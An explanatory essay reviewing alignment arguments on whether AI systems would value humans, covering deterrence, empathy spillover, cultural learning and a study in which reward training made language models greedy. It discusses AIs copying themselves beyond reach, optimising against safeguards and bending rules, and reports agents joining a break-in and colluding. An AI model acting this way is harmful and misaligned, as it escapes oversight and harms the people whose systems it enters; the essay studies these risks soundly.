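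Barnett puts more weight on institutions that reward people more for helping others than for hurting them. He doesn't think such institutions arise automatically. If shops never penalised shoplifters, for example, selfish people would have good reason to steal. His comment is about humans, but the same reasoning could apply to AI systems that needed to earn money, keep contracts and obey the law.

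Institutions deter a selfish agent only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. Suppose stealing something is worth 50 to a thief who has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. The penalty then has to exceed 500 to deter him. A human thief has plenty to lose, since other people control his freedom, income and reputation. An AI that could run its own power stations, make its own chips and copy itself beyond anyone's reach would have less to lose, and it might also be harder to catch.

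The reader's proposal has the same weakness. It relies on a child being unable to feed herself or replace her mother. An AI system today needs people to supply electricity and repair computers, but it needs their work more than their wellbeing. An unhappy engineer can keep a data centre running, just as a reliable mother makes dinner whatever her mood. An AI that replaced those engineers with machines would lose even this reason to value them.

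An AI may depend heavily on people's approval during training. This dependence would teach it to care about people only if their approval matched their actual wellbeing, and a satisfied evaluator may have overlooked something harmful. If the AI later stopped depending on approval, its designers would be relying on a learned value to persist. Whether learned values do persist remains poorly tested, even in simple agents.

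### Spillover as a starting point

Millidge is more hopeful. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he suggests that spillover might lead an AI to care about people if it represented their situations much like its own. Training on human writing could make these representations more similar. But an AI spread across a data centre has no human body, and people can copy it, which could limit the similarity.

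A commenter under the post doubts that an AI would have enough in common with humans. People can sympathise with pain because they have felt it, but an AI shares none of our physiology and might model humans entirely separately from itself. Millidge agrees that much depends on how the AI thinks of itself. He expects that to depend on how its training data portray AI and how people train it.

Millidge sees spillover only as a starting point for training. Engineers could measure an AI's responses to test cases, and could choose training data or edit its internal representations to encourage its reward model to extend to human experiences. Another commenter objects that empathy is only a rough stand-in for what people want, and is likely to fail under strong optimisation. Millidge agrees, and thinks the task is to limit how strongly an AI optimises against its safeguards. The commenter doubts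 that anyone could even measure this.

Engineers might well solve the problem of unlearning with further training that rewards the AI whenever people are doing well. But the AI's concern for people would then depend on a social reward the engineers chose, no longer on self-interest alone.

### Values learned from culture

Millidge also suspects that much of human morality comes from culture rather than inborn social instincts. He thinks people's predictive models of the world absorb moral ideas from the data around them, and that an AI trained on human writing could do the same. He notes that language models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases. If he is right, an agent could acquire good values without a selfish reward or an inborn social drive.

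Byrnes agrees that current language models are basically fine, which he thinks is mostly because they learned to imitate people. But he doubts that people absorb culture this way. He thinks people copy others because inborn drives make them want to, which is why they copy those they admire more than those they don't. An AI could predict everything a culture admires without wanting to live by it.

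He also doubts that imitation will remain so important. He expects a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating human data. Even if that doesn't happen, he expects learning from rewards to account for more and more of AI systems' behaviour. He also thinks competition will favour systems that are determined and willing to bend rules, because they will have to get things done among people who are trying to manipulate them.

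Piche and colleagues took several language models that had cooperative tendencies from their earlier training and rewarded each for its own score in three games. One was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the choices labelled A and B so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In the other two, a pair of players divided items between them, in one case after exchanging messages. The models became greedy in all three games. A larger model that hadn't had this training was so cooperative that the greedy ones could exploit it.

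So selfish rewards can override cooperative behaviour learned from human data, at least in the games that supply the rewards. The experiment does not show whether the models also became less considerate elsewhere. Piche and colleagues used a different training method, which takes account of how each model's moves affect the other's success. Their models cooperated but punished greedy partners, which is closer to tit-for-tat than to concern for the partner.

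AI agents outside such games sometimes help others even when they gain nothing. Brennan and colleagues describe the incident in the summer of 2026 in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent investigators found cases in which agents cooperated with others without benefiting themselves. Nobody has established where this behaviour came from, but the agents may have picked it up from human writing or from training that rewarded teamwork. They were also helping one another rather than the people whose systems they had broken into.
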